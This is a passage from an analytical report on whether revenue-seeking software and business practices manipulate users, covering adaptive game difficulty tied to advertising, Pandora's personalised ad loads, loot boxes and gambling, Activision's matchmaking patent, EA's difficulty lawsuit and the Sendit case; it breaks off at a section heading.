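The no-sale comparison is unusually hard to run here, though, because retraining the agent without payment for advertisements would leave it with no reward, and every difficulty would score the same. An investigator would have to choose a substitute reward, such as the number of days a player stays, and the result would depend partly on that choice. Comparing the agent's difficulty settings with the original ones would not solve the problem, because the original designers may also have set their levels with advertising in mind.

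Incentive is the easiest to establish here of the four axes that Carroll and colleagues use to characterise manipulation. The agent is rewarded when players watch advertisements, and a harder level makes a player more likely to fail and then watch one. The case for intent is also stronger than for a bandit algorithm. The planner simulates what players will do after each choice and picks the choice that leads to the most advertisements, so it acts on the incentive through planning, as Carroll and colleagues use the term. Its designers also knew that difficulty could lead players to watch advertisements and built the system to use this effect.

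The player sees an ordinary level and an offer of help in exchange for watching an advertisement, which she is free to refuse. Nothing in the level shows her that the software chose its seed using an estimate of how willing she is to watch. Chang and colleagues do not mention telling players about the adjustment or the experiment. If manipulation is hidden influence, the cultivation stage is a good candidate, even though watching each advertisement is voluntary.

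Harm is the hardest to judge. More players got further into both games, and the agent is meant to protect players who would quit over hard levels. Chang and colleagues conclude that it reconciles the company's revenue with the player's experience, but they report no measure of enjoyment, regret or time spent. They also give no separate results for receptive players, who are the most likely to be worse off. If these players would have enjoyed the original levels more, other players' gains could hide that loss in the combined results.

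*Flow of the Game*, which analysed detailed records of taps in a mobile game, found that rewarded advertisements raised players' engagement more when they perceived the game as more challenging. This suggests that difficulty followed by help can be good for players, but higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean they are better off, because people can keep playing a game they would rather have stopped playing.

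*Selling bonus actions in video games*, a theoretical study, gives a reason to expect the company's interests and the player's to differ. It models the sale of extra moves in puzzle games, either before an attempt or after a failure. In casual games, where even weak players have a fair chance of winning, players do best if the company sells extra moves only after a failure, but that is never the most profitable arrangement. Their interests differ even though the company in the model chooses only when to sell moves and at what price.

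### When to offer the advertisement at all

The Monetization Agent changes the game's difficulty and treats the offer of an advertisement as fixed. In *Incentivized actions in freemium games*, Sheng, Ryan and colleagues (2020) ask when a company should make the offer. Their theory covers rewarded actions in general, such as watching advertisements, filling out surveys and installing other apps.

Rewarded actions, such as watching an advertisement, bring in a few cents each, while purchases bring in far more. Candy Crush Saga once let players earn lives or items through rewarded actions, but its publisher, King, removed all advertising from the game in June 2013. Whether removing advertising makes sense depends on how many stuck players pay and how many quit when they can no longer watch an advertisement.

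In the model, a player who has lost patience with her progress pays with probability *m*, takes a rewarded action with probability *w*, or quits with probability *q*. If the company withdraws the rewarded action, a share α of the players who would have taken it pay instead, and the rest quit. The chance of a payment becomes *m* + α*w*, and the chance of quitting becomes *q* + (1 − α)*w*. Sheng and colleagues call α "cannibalization" because it measures how much rewarded actions reduce sales.

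Let a payment be worth 1 and a rewarded action *k*. Offering the action changes the company's immediate income by *w*(*k* − α), so a company that looked no further would withdraw it whenever α was greater than *k*. But withdrawing it also makes people quit, and they might have paid later. If the probabilities stay the same throughout the game, Sheng and colleagues prove that the company should withdraw the action only when α reaches

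α* = [*m* + (1 − *m*)*k*] ÷ [*wk* + 1 − *w*].

They estimated the probabilities from the records of 5,000 players of Survival of Primitive, a game by the Chinese developer Ebo. *m* is about 0.21 and *w* about 0.76. Ebo did not share its revenue figures, so they assumed that *k* is 0.05. A company that counted only immediate income would withdraw rewarded actions if more than 5 percent of the players who used them would pay instead. A company that counted all future income would withdraw them only if the share reached about 90 percent. As with the difficulty of the puzzle boards, the best policy depends heavily on how much future income the reward includes.

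The probabilities may also change as players become more attached to the game. Sheng and colleagues find that a company should then often offer rewarded actions to new players and withdraw them later. At first the offer keeps people playing who would otherwise leave and helps them get further into the game. Once they have put in enough time, more of them will pay rather than quit. In calculations based on the Ebo data, the best policy of this kind was at most 6 percent below the maximum possible revenue, whatever the value of α. Always making the offer lost up to 77 percent, and never making it lost up to 85 percent.

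Sheng and colleagues' proof that it is best to offer help early and withdraw it later requires α to rise quickly enough as players progress. They give a counterexample in which the company should withhold the offer at first and make it later. They also assume that more engaged players are less likely to quit, but in the Ebo data the estimated chance of quitting was about 1 percent for people who played least each day and 3 percent for those who played most.

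The best policy also depends on who the players are. A working adult may prefer making a small payment to watching 30 seconds of advertising, while a child may have plenty of time and little money. Under the model, it is therefore better to offer rewarded actions more freely in games for young people. The same applies to social games, because a player who stays may bring in friends.

Withdrawing the advertisement makes the obstacle harder to pass even if the level does not change, because the player is left with only the more expensive way past it. Pape and colleagues saw a similar effect when a company closed the free route through its gates and more players paid. A system that also controlled the levels could make them harder at the same time. Sheng and colleagues note that a company would need a POMDP if it could not observe engagement directly. Chang and colleagues later used this kind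 of model to control difficulty.

Ebo always offered rewarded actions, so nobody could estimate α from its records. Sheng and colleagues advise companies to measure it by making the offer only some of the time. The same experiment would help an auditor, because the no-sale comparison depends on what players do when they meet an obstacle and cannot buy relief. If a company withdrew every form of paid relief for a random group of players, the auditor could count how many kept trying and how many left.

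## Pandora's experiment with personal advertising loads

On the free version of Pandora, an American music-streaming service, advertisements are the obstacle, whereas in the games above they are a way past one. At the time of Pandora's two large experiments, a listener could stop the advertisements from interrupting the music by subscribing for $4.99 a month. Economists call advertising an implicit price because listeners give up time and patience in exchange for free music. Pandora can vary this price between listeners by changing each listener's advertising load, the number of advertisements they hear per hour.

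### What more advertising did to 35 million listeners

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly placed some of them in nine groups. Each group got three, four or six breaks an hour, with one advertisement per break, two per break, or alternating between one and two. A much larger control group kept the usual four breaks an hour, alternating between one and two advertisements. Everyone stayed in the same group for 21 months.

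The planned loads ranged from three to 12 advertisements an hour, but the groups' actual averages ranged only from 2.7 to 5.0, because Pandora changed the load only in its mobile app and often had no suitable advertisement to play. Advertisers pay to reach particular audiences, such as men aged 25 to 44 in San Diego, and limit how often one person hears the same message.

Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1 percent. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether, and sessions got only slightly shorter. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so an experiment of a month or two would have measured only a third of it.

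An extra advertisement per hour also raised the share of listeners who were subscribers at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points, a sizeable effect given that only about 1.1 percent had been paying before it began. But it raised the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so Pandora lost more than two listeners for each subscriber it gained. Listeners over 55 were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave. A company could use these differences to play more advertisements to listeners who are likely to subscribe and fewer to those who are likely to leave.

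From its ordinary records alone, Pandora could have wrongly concluded that more advertising reduces subscriptions. Within the control group, listeners who heard more advertisements per hour were less likely to subscribe. One possible reason is that people who listen all day hear fewer advertisements per hour, because they use up the ones Pandora is allowed to play them, and may also be the keenest to subscribe.

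### The second experiment

Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, used a later experiment to work out who should hear more. It began in mid-2016, lasted 18 months and covered more than seven million users. Reiley and Zhang worked for Pandora, which did not let the researchers publish its revenue in dollars. An earlier version of the study, *Personalized Versioning*, gives the loads that the seven groups were meant to get and the loads they got:

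| Planned breaks per hour | Advertisements per break | Advertisements heard per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 4 (usual load) | 2, but at most 1 in the first break | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.7 |

Over the 18 months, an extra advertisement per hour increased the number of subscribers by about 5 percent and reduced listening on the free version by 1.8 percent. The effect on subscriptions levelled off within six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize. A company that stopped the test after six months would therefore see the whole gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening.

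### Moving advertisements to the people who will pay

Suppose two listeners each hear four advertisements an hour, and each extra hourly advertisement raises the first listener's chance of subscribing by 1 percentage point and the second's by 0.1 points. If Pandora moves two hourly advertisements from the second listener to the first, the first becomes 2 points more likely to subscribe and the second 0.2 points less likely. The expected number of subscriptions rises by 0.018, worth about 9 cents a month at a subscription price of $4.99. The total number of advertisements stays the same if both listen for equally long.

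To personalize advertising loads for millions of people, Goli, Reiley and Zhang needed to predict how each would respond. They trained three models on data from December 2016, six months into the experiment. The first predicts whether a listener will use the free version, subscribe or do neither. The second predicts how many hours she will listen if she uses the free version, and the third predicts how many advertisements per hour she will actually hear. The models use more than 120 facts about each listener from before the experiment, including her listening habits, her responses to advertisements and census data about where she lives.

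The researchers trained the models on half of the listeners and tested them on the other half. They sorted this second half into five equal groups by how much the models expected the heaviest advertising load to raise subscriptions. That load had hardly any effect on subscriptions in the lowest group, so the models had identified listeners whom more advertising would not lead to subscribe. The ranking still held a year later.

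The software then gives each listener whichever of the seven loads has the highest score,

*m* × *P*(subscribes) − λ × *N*,

where *m* is the profit from a subscription, *N* is the number of advertisements she is likely to hear, and λ is a charge for each one. The charge stops the software from giving everyone the heaviest load. If the resulting plan uses more advertisements than Pandora has sold, the researchers raise λ and try again until the total matches.

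The score does not penalise the software for driving a listener away. Once she leaves, she hears no advertisements, so the penalty for playing them to her disappears and the software can play them to someone else. Fixing the total protects the number of advertisements Pandora delivers now, but not the size of its future audience. Goli, Reiley and Zhang report that the plan barely changed listening in its first three months, but this is weak reassurance because listeners take more than a year to react fully.

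### A gain of 7 percent

With the same number of advertisements overall, the personal loads produced 7 percent more subscribers than the usual load, and so 7 percent more subscription profit. To get as many subscribers with the same load for everyone, Pandora would have had to play over 22 percent more advertisements.

Pandora had assigned all the loads at random, and the software chose none of them. The researchers searched the second half of the data for listeners who happened to have received the load the software would have picked. They counted how many of these listeners subscribed, giving more weight to those from smaller groups. Because the loads were random, these listeners can represent everyone to whom the software would have given the same load. The 7 percent is therefore based on what listeners did, although the researchers used a model to select which listeners to count.

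The claim that advertising profit would not fall is less well supported. The researchers held the number of advertisements constant, but they could not see what each advertiser paid. An advertisement may be worth more or less depending on who hears it, and it may work less well on someone who has already heard five that hour.

*Personalized Versioning* states that Pandora did not adopt the algorithm, but the company was interested in related ideas. Pandora (2017) told investors that better advertising technology and its data science could help it "intelligently raise ad load", and Pandora (2018) reported a slight increase in load. In both sets of remarks, executives discussed ad load without mentioning increases for the listeners most likely to subscribe.

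Pandora did push subscriptions in less selective ways. Inside Radio's *Free Pandora Now Means More Commercials* (2017) reported that the company had increased the number of ads on its free version to as many as 11 in some hours, while preparing to focus on paid plans. Pandora also used its own ad slots to promote subscriptions. According to AdExchanger's *Pandora Doubles Down On Ads To Make 2017 Its Big Comeback Year*, its finance chief said the company had overdone this promotion and linked it to a fall in monthly listeners from 79 million to 77 million.

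### What the load would be with no subscription to sell

Goli, Reiley and Zhang illustrate the company's incentives with a simple model of one listener, which also allows a no-sale comparison. The free version is worth θ − α*z* to her, where *z* is the advertising load and α is how much she dislikes advertisements. The paid version is worth θ − β*p*, where *p* is the price and β is how much she minds paying. Using neither is worth zero. She is more likely to choose an option the more it is worth, with some randomness. The company earns γ per advertisement and spends *c* on serving her, so its expected profit is

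*P*(free) × (γ*z* − *c*) + *P*(paid) × (*p* − *c*).

The table applies the illustrative values from *Personalized Versioning* (θ = 4, γ = 0.5, *c* = 1, *p* = 5) to two listeners who dislike advertisements equally (α = 2). The loads are in the model's own units.

| Listener | Most profitable load without a subscription to sell | Most profitable load with one |
|---|---|---|
| Minds paying a lot (β = 1.8) | 2.6 | 2.7 |
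| Minds paying less (β = 1) | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The company gives both listeners the same advertising load if it has no subscription to sell, but when it has one, it sharply raises the load for the listener who is more willing to pay. Raising her load from 2.6 to 4.7 increases her chance of subscribing only from 22 to 27 percent, while her chance of leaving rises from 61 to 73 percent. The company still earns more overall, because it earns 4 from a subscriber and only about 0.3 from a free listener at the lower load.

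As with the Monetization Agent, the comparison is harder to run on the software that assigns the actual advertising loads, because its score rewards only sales. An investigator could substitute another goal, such as keeping as many listeners as possible, and use Pandora's randomised data to see who would then hear fewer advertisements.

### How the researchers measured the loss to listeners

Goli, Reiley and Zhang estimate that the personal ad loads would lower consumer welfare by 2 percent on average compared with the usual load, though welfare would rise for 41.2 percent of users. Older listeners and those in richer postal areas would lose more, because the software is less likely to give them the lightest load. The researchers treat these groups as more willing to pay, but they did not measure this directly because the subscription price never changed.

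This estimate depends much more heavily on a model than the 7 percent does. The researchers define a listener's welfare as

*U* = ln(1 + [e^(*v*₁/Λ) + e^(*v*₂/Λ)]^Λ),

where *v*₁ is the value to her of the free version at her load, *v*₂ is the value of the paid version, and Λ reflects how closely one substitutes for the other. The formula gives the average value of her best option after allowing for random differences in taste. The researchers infer the values from choices. If a heavier load leads many similar people to abandon the free version, the model concludes that the load has made it much worse.

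In this model, *U* also equals −ln(*P*₀), where *P*₀ is the predicted chance that she uses neither version. If that chance is 35 percent, her welfare is 1.05, and a 2 percent loss of welfare means the chance rises to about 35.7 percent. A listener who puts up with more advertisements therefore counts as worse off only to the extent that they raise the predicted chance of people like her giving up Pandora.

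That is reasonable if people leave when a service stops being worth their time. It misses harm to people who keep listening out of habit or who have not yet noticed the change. The model was also trained on data from the sixth month, when the number of active listeners was still changing in response to the new loads, so it may understate both the harm from more advertisements and the benefit from fewer.

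The 2 percent also does not translate into money. The model sets the value of using neither version at zero. Adding the same amount to the value of all three options would change the percentage without changing any choice, so the direction of the average effect is more informative than its size.

### Price discrimination or hidden targeting

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same thing, as when a cinema gives students a discount. Pandora's personal ad loads fit this description well. Everyone faces the same subscription price, a listener hears exactly the ads she would be paying to remove, and younger people and those in poorer areas tend to hear fewer ads.

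Goli, Reiley and Zhang add that a company with a single advertising load has a reason to make the free version worse for everyone, as a maker of damaged goods would. Personal loads concentrate the damage on people likely to pay. Listeners might be better off with personal loads if Pandora would otherwise have played 22 percent more advertisements to everybody. The researchers compare welfare only with its level under the usual load, but a general increase was a realistic alternative because Pandora was already raising its loads.

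Students know about the cinema's discount, but a Pandora listener would not know that someone else heard half as many advertisements, or that she heard so many because software predicted she would pay to avoid them. Goli, Huang and colleagues point out that people are less likely to compare advertising loads than posted prices, because they experience the load over time.

Companies may find it useful to personalise quality rather than price. Amazon and Staples angered the public when they tried charging customers different prices, and Goli, Reiley and Zhang observe that people seem much more accepting of personalised quality. If people accept it only because they cannot see it, their acceptance does little to justify the practice.

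The personal loads fit the view of manipulation as hidden influence, because the listener cannot see why she hears six advertisements an hour. If she knew, she might refuse to subscribe and wait for a lighter load. Neither experiment tested whether the company would still gain the extra subscriptions if it told listeners how it set their loads.

A company could also let listeners choose how much advertising they hear. *Hit the GAS*, a theoretical study of platforms such as Netflix and Spotify, considers plans that combine different fees with different amounts of advertising. A service might offer the usual number of ads for free, half as many for $2 and none for $5. It would still be charging people to avoid ads, but every listener would see the same three offers, and the service wouldn't play more ads to people who seemed likely to pay to avoid them.

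## Loot boxes and the suspicion that games are rigged to sell them

A loot box is an in-game purchase whose contents depend on chance. A player knows the price of one box but not how many she will need, whereas Pandora's listeners knew the price of stopping the advertisements. If a box may contain a stronger weapon or a better footballer, a player who keeps losing can buy it in the hope of losing less. Many players suspect that game companies make them lose on purpose to sell more boxes. One large company patented a way of arranging matches to encourage purchases, and another faced a lawsuit over adaptive difficulty, but neither the patent nor the lawsuit produced evidence that a game on sale worked this way.

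### Relief at an unknown price

Some loot boxes hold only outfits and decorations, but others hold items that help a player win. In the Ultimate Team mode of FIFA, a football series from Electronic Arts (EA), players build a team from packs of footballer cards. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Lawsuit alleging FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' shenanigans has been dropped* explains that the footballers with the best statistics are the rarest. A player on a losing streak can carry on with the team she has or buy packs in the hope of getting a better striker. Many games also let players earn boxes slowly, so buying one can replace hours of repetitive play.

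The chance of getting a particular valuable item can be below 1 percent, according to *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms in video games* (2025). If the chance is exactly 1 percent and a box costs $2.50, a player will need 100 boxes on average, or $250. Half of players will have the item after 69 boxes, but about 5 percent still won't have it after spending $750 on 300 boxes. Unless the game guarantees the item after a certain number of purchases, the next box is no more likely to contain it than the first was. Players often believe otherwise and keep buying, like gamblers chasing their losses. Loot boxes, like slot machines, reward players after an unpredictable number of tries, a pattern that psychologists have long known to produce habits that are hard to break.

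In competitive games, relief bought by one player also makes the game harder for others. Someone who buys a better football team becomes a harder opponent, whereas paying to skip a wait in a puzzle game does not make anyone else wait longer. If half the players buy stronger teams, the other half will lose more often, even if no software adjusts anything.

Many buyers are children. *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), from DCMS, the British culture department, reports a survey in which 45 percent of nearly 2,500 children had spent money on loot boxes. A third of the parents surveyed lacked even a basic understanding of them. Parents may not notice the spending afterwards either. In *Can consumers accurately identify loot boxes and loot box receipts?*, Hall, Hall and colleagues (2026) asked 595 adults to tell loot box receipts from other receipts. The adults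 averaged 0.97 on a scale where 0 means guessing and about 2.8 is perfect, and parents did worse than other adults.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Surveys consistently find that people who spend more on loot boxes have more symptoms of problem gambling, such as chasing losses or borrowing money to bet. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that loot box spending and problem gambling severity shared about 5 percent of their variation (η² = 0.054). For other in-game purchases, the figure was 0.4 percent. This suggests that the element of chance matters, since people who just like spending money on games should have spent heavily on both.

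Two reviews in 2021 pooled the early studies and found similar correlations between loot box spending and problem gambling. *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*, by Garea, Drummond and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.26. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* found 0.27, with a positive relationship in 12 of 13 publications. A correlation of this size accounts for about 7 percent of the variation, so a gambling problem can't be diagnosed from a player's spending alone. Larger differences appear when researchers compare buyers with non-buyers. *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People* (Wardle and Zendle, 2021) studied 3,549 people aged 16 to 24 in Great Britain and found that buyers had 4.4 times the odds of being problem gamblers, after adjusting for impulsivity and other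 factors.

The link also appears among people who already gamble. *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 3,709 Canadian adults who gambled at least once a month and played video games. More than half of those who had bought loot boxes in the past year met the criteria for moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with about a fifth of those who had not. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for time and money spent on other forms of gambling. Only electronic gambling machines had a stronger association with problem gambling.

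### Which comes first

Buying loot boxes might lead people to gamble, or people who already gamble might be drawn to loot boxes. Something else, such as a taste for risk, might lead people to do both. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at one time, so they have begun to follow the same people for months.

In 2023, Brooks and Clark reported that young adults who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later, while spending on other items in games did not predict this. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, tried to repeat the result in British Columbia. They recruited through social media and discarded 60 percent of the first survey's responses, many probably from bots. That left 83 people who said they did not currently gamble. Only 54 of them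 answered again six months later, and seven of those 54 had started gambling.

Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31 percent higher odds of starting to gamble, but with only seven cases this could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.118). Using the 2023 results as a starting point, Palmer and colleagues then estimated the increase at 27 percent, with a Bayes factor of about 7.5, which is moderate evidence for a real link. But much of that evidence comes from the first study, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation. Also, 35 of the 83 had gambled before the study, so "starting" is a loose description.

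The result for spending was clearer. Spending twice as much on loot boxes predicted spending about a third more on gambling six months later, even after Palmer and colleagues adjusted for other in-game purchases.

A Belgian study surveyed 561 people aged 10 to 17, then surveyed them again a year later. According to Taylor & Francis' *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements more likely to start*, those who had used gambling-like features in games were more likely to gamble with real money a year later. Gambling in the first year did not predict use of the features in the second, which counts against the idea that gamblers seek them out. The effect was modest. The study also grouped loot boxes with prize wheels, casino-style games and videos of other people gambling, and it scored a teenager who had tried one of these once in the past year the same as one who did so every day.

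Children can buy loot boxes years before they can legally enter a casino, so a child drawn to both would usually come to loot boxes first. That order is therefore weaker evidence that loot boxes lead to gambling than it might be elsewhere. The British government concluded in 2022 that the evidence showed an association with gambling harm but had not established a cause. *ANJ Study Finds 39% of French Teenagers Play Gambling Style Games* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a newer French survey, with 5,000 responses, also cannot prove that gambling-style games are a gateway to gambling.

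One study found that players with gambling problems spent less after a company removed loot boxes from its game Heroes of the Storm, according to Hall and colleagues' summary of the research. Removing the loot boxes provided half of a no-sale comparison, but the study measured what players spent, not whether the game treated them differently.

None of these surveys recorded how hard the game had been for each person, only what people spent and how they gambled. All of the correlations could therefore appear whether a game had fixed difficulty or secretly made likely buyers lose.

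The findings suggest that a system might harm people with gambling problems if it learned to sell loot boxes. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress when normalized to disposable income* (2025) cites research in which people at the greatest risk of gambling harm often outspent people at low risk who had higher incomes. Software rewarded for sales would learn which players respond to an obstacle by spending. Many of those players might have gambling problems, so the software could end up targeting them without any data on gambling.

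### Activision's patent, step by step

Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, filed a patent application in 2015 for matchmaking software, which decides who plays with whom in an online game. The United States granted it in October 2017. Its title is *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games*, and a microtransaction is a small purchase inside a game. The method in its first claim has four steps:

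1. The software finds an item that a player does not have but might want, judging by her preferences or by how useful the item is on a particular level.
2. It finds a second player who has the item.
3. It puts the two players in the same session, because one may want the item and the other owns it.
4. It records in the first player's profile whether she bought the item.

*Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017) quotes an example in which the software matches a junior player with a highly skilled sniper. The junior player may then want to buy the sniper's rifle. The patent claim does not specify how the software should use its record of purchases, but a learning system could learn from that record which matches sell the most rifles.

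The match is an obstacle if the sniper is an opponent, because he then makes it harder to win as well as advertising the rifle. The claim also allows him to be a teammate, since it requires only that the two play in the same session. *Unfair play?* (King, Delfabbro and colleagues, 2019), a review of game patents, describes the player as facing a superior opponent who has the item. A game that worked this way would meet all three conditions for an obstacle-and-relief strategy, because the software would control the match, aim at purchases and choose a harder opponent when it predicted a sale.

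The patent also covers what happens after a purchase. The software may put the buyer into a session where her new weapon is especially effective, which makes her think she bought well and encourages her to buy again. She would credit the weapon for wins that came partly from the matchmaking. This is closer to deception than a countdown with a price beside it, because the software would be changing the evidence she uses to judge the weapon's worth.

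Activision told Gwaltney that a research team had filed the patent independently of its game studios, and that it "has not been implemented in-game." Kotaku's *Activision Patents Matchmaking That Encourages Players To Buy Microtransactions* (2017) reports that Bungie, which made Destiny for Activision, also denied using it. Both statements date from October 2017, so they cannot rule out later use.

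### What a patent is evidence of

To get the right to stop others from using an invention, a patent applicant has to describe it well enough for a specialist to build it, but does not have to build it or show that it makes money. Activision's patent therefore shows that people at the company had worked out how to arrange matches to sell items, and that the company thought the method worth protecting. The patent makes such a system hard to dismiss as far-fetched, but it provides almost no evidence about whether any player ever encountered one.

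The lack of a patent would not clear a company either. King and colleagues found 429 patents that mentioned both games and microtransactions, and kept 13 after removing irrelevant patents and near-duplicates. They warn that companies leave many game systems unpatented to avoid disclosing them, so the 13 patents show what some companies have considered but do not represent games in general.

Chang and colleagues, by contrast, have evidence from a deployed system. They ran their Monetization Agent on real players of two commercial games and measured how many advertisements the players watched. To learn as much about Activision's method, an investigator would need records of which matches a game arranged and which outcomes it rewarded the matchmaking software for.

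### Electronic Arts' research on difficulty

EA did put adaptive difficulty into some of its games, but the stated purpose was to keep people playing for as long as possible, not to sell loot boxes. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe the system in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*.

The system treats a game as a series of levels. After each attempt, a player wins and moves on, loses and tries again, or leaves for good. Let *w* be her chance of winning, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be her chances of leaving after a win and after a loss. If she can expect to play *A* more rounds from the start of the next level, and *B* more from another attempt at this one, the total she can expect to play is

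1 + *w*(1 − *c*₁)*A* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*₂)*B*.

The system picks the difficulty that makes this total largest, taking account of how the choice affects later levels.

In an invented example, a player who stays after a win plays an average of *A* = 40 further rounds, and one who stays after a loss plays *B* = 41, because she still has this level to finish. If a player leaves after 2 percent of wins, a win leads to an average of 0.98 × 40 = 39.2 further rounds. If she leaves after 10 percent of losses, a loss leads to 0.90 × 41 = 36.9 rounds, so the system makes the level easier. If a more patient player leaves after only 3 percent of losses, a loss leads to 39.8 rounds, so the system makes the level harder for her, even if the company has nothing to sell.

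An auditor could easily mistake this for an obstacle-and-relief strategy. It would become one if the system were rewarded for sales. Suppose the company also sells help after a loss, and counts the average income from it as worth three rounds of play. Adding that term to the same calculation makes a loss by the less patient player worth 39.9, more than a win, so the system makes her level harder too.

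Xue and colleagues did not include that term. They report that the system increased engagement by up to 9 percent and had a neutral effect on revenue from players. This does not support the suspicion that EA's software created obstacles to sell their removal, although revenue could have risen from some players and fallen from others. The result also fits poorly with the assumption that harder games always sell more, as did the puzzle game that earned more by getting easier.

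### The lawsuit over player packs

EA also held a patent on dynamic difficulty adjustment, and in November 2020 three Californian players sued the company over it. The case was *Zajonc v. Electronic Arts*, according to Sporf's *A lawsuit against FIFA 'scripting' has been dropped*. FIFA players call the suspected rigging "scripting".

The players alleged that EA used the technology in the Ultimate Team modes of its football, American football and ice hockey games. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, they claimed that it made the footballers on a user's team perform worse than their listed abilities. The user would lose, blame her team and buy more packs. Advertising Law Updates' *Loot Boxes, Dynamic Difficulty Underpin Class-Action Complaint Against Electronic Arts* adds that EA allegedly did this without users' knowledge.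 If the claim had been true, the new packs would have been partly worthless too, since the software could also have weakened any star she found in them.

GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* reports that EA had said the technology was meant to keep players from becoming bored or frustrated. The company denied using it in these modes. It gave the plaintiffs technical information and let them speak to its engineers, and they withdrew the case on February 11, 2021 (PocketGamer.biz, *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*; year from Francis, 2021).

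In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, EA says the information confirmed that Ultimate Team had no adaptive difficulty or scripting. It adds that the patented technology was never in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and that it would not use it to help or hinder players in any online multiplayer mode. This is compatible with the work of Xue and colleagues, who studied games where players progress through levels.

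The withdrawal is good evidence in EA's favour, because the plaintiffs had seen more than any outside player could and would have had every reason to continue if the engineers' answers had supported their claim. But the explanation for the withdrawal comes from EA, which has an interest in it, and no judge ruled on whether the claim was true. EA's statement does not include the technical information or say whether the plaintiffs could inspect the code and match records themselves, so outsiders cannot check its denial.

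Other legal disputes over loot boxes involve different complaints. Palmer and colleagues mention a class action against EA in British Columbia over unlicensed gambling and "vanishingly small odds", and the American settlement over the game Genshin Impact also concerned how a company sold its boxes. A company can mislead buyers about the odds without changing the game's difficulty.

### Why losing streaks cannot settle the matter

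Long losing streaks are common in a fair game. A player with an even chance of winning each match has about a 55 percent chance of losing at least six in a row at some point in 100 matches. If a million people each play 100 matches, about 44,000 will lose ten in a row. Those players are the most likely to complain online, so one would expect forums to be full of such stories whether or not the game is rigged.

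Buying a pack can seem to confirm the suspicion. If the same player buys one after six straight losses, she will on average win three of her next six matches, even if the pack contains nothing useful. To her, it looks as if the game made her lose until she paid and then let her win. Activision's patent describes software that would arrange something like this on purpose, but chance alone can produce the same experience.

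Matchmaking designed only to create even matches can also cause streaks. It gives a player stronger opponents after she wins, so a good run often ends in several defeats. She may also be losing to people who have bought better teams. In both cases the game has become harder, as she believes, but not because the software raised the difficulty to sell her something.

A player who never notices a streak cannot rule out rigging either. Suppose a company lowered her chance of winning from 50 to 47 percent whenever it thought she might buy a pack. She would need to record about 2,200 of those matches to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. Even then she would know only that she was losing more than half of them. To find out whether sales were the reason, someone would have to compare her matches with those of equally skilled players who were unlikely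 to buy, and she cannot see how the software sets those players' odds.

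## What regulators have punished: Sendit and Genshin Impact

The US government's case against the messaging app Sendit is simpler than a player's claim that a game is rigged, because it accuses the company of inventing the obstacle. The player has to prove that someone made a real match harder in order to sell her something. The government's case against the game Genshin Impact, which ended in a $20 million settlement, concerned how the company described what it sold to get players past the obstacle. Neither case required the government to show that a company had made a real obstacle too difficult.

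### Paying to learn who sent a message

Sendit works alongside apps such as Snapchat and Instagram. A user posts a link to a prompt, such as "ask me anything", and her friends reply through Sendit, which hides their names. She can read the replies for free, but Iconic Hearts, the company behind the app, makes its money by selling the senders' names, so the obstacle is missing information.

The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the reply often came from Iconic Hearts, not a friend. From early 2021 until at least late 2024, the company allegedly sent about 279 million fake messages, drawn from a stock of more than 175 messages. Some were flirtatious ("I like you guess who it is") and others menacing ("I know what you did"). They looked like any other anonymous reply, and each had a "who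 sent it" button underneath.

If the stock held about 175 messages, each was sent about 1.6 million times on average. According to Malwarebytes' *Sendit tricked kids, harvested their data, and faked messages, FTC claims* (2025), the company claims around 25 million users, which would mean about 11 fake messages per user.

The button led to an offer of a "Diamond Membership", and members later saw a second offer. The department alleges that buyers got the following:

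| Purchase | Usual price | What it revealed about a real sender | What it revealed about a fake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond Membership | $8.99 or $9.99 a week | A vague hint, such as a city or a type of phone | An invented hint |
| "Reveal" | A further $29.99 | The sender's display name | There was no sender to name |

A user who wanted the name behind one real message would therefore have paid about $40. The membership renewed every week until she cancelled it. The app disclosed this only in tiny grey print below the button. A year at $9.99 a week comes to about $520. Many users complained that they had meant to pay only once.

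Iconic Hearts often offered the "Reveal" only after a user had bought the membership and received a useless hint. The company could get the names of real senders from their social media accounts, so it could have given members what they thought they were buying. If the allegation is true, the vague hint was a second obstacle, which users encountered only after paying to remove the first.

In February 2022, Apple threatened to remove Sendit from its app store after many complaints and refund requests. The department alleges that Hunter Rice, the company's founder and chief executive, falsely promised Apple that the hints would be more specific and that all messages would come from real people. The hints allegedly stayed the same for at least two more years, and the fake messages continued.

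### A post that nobody could see

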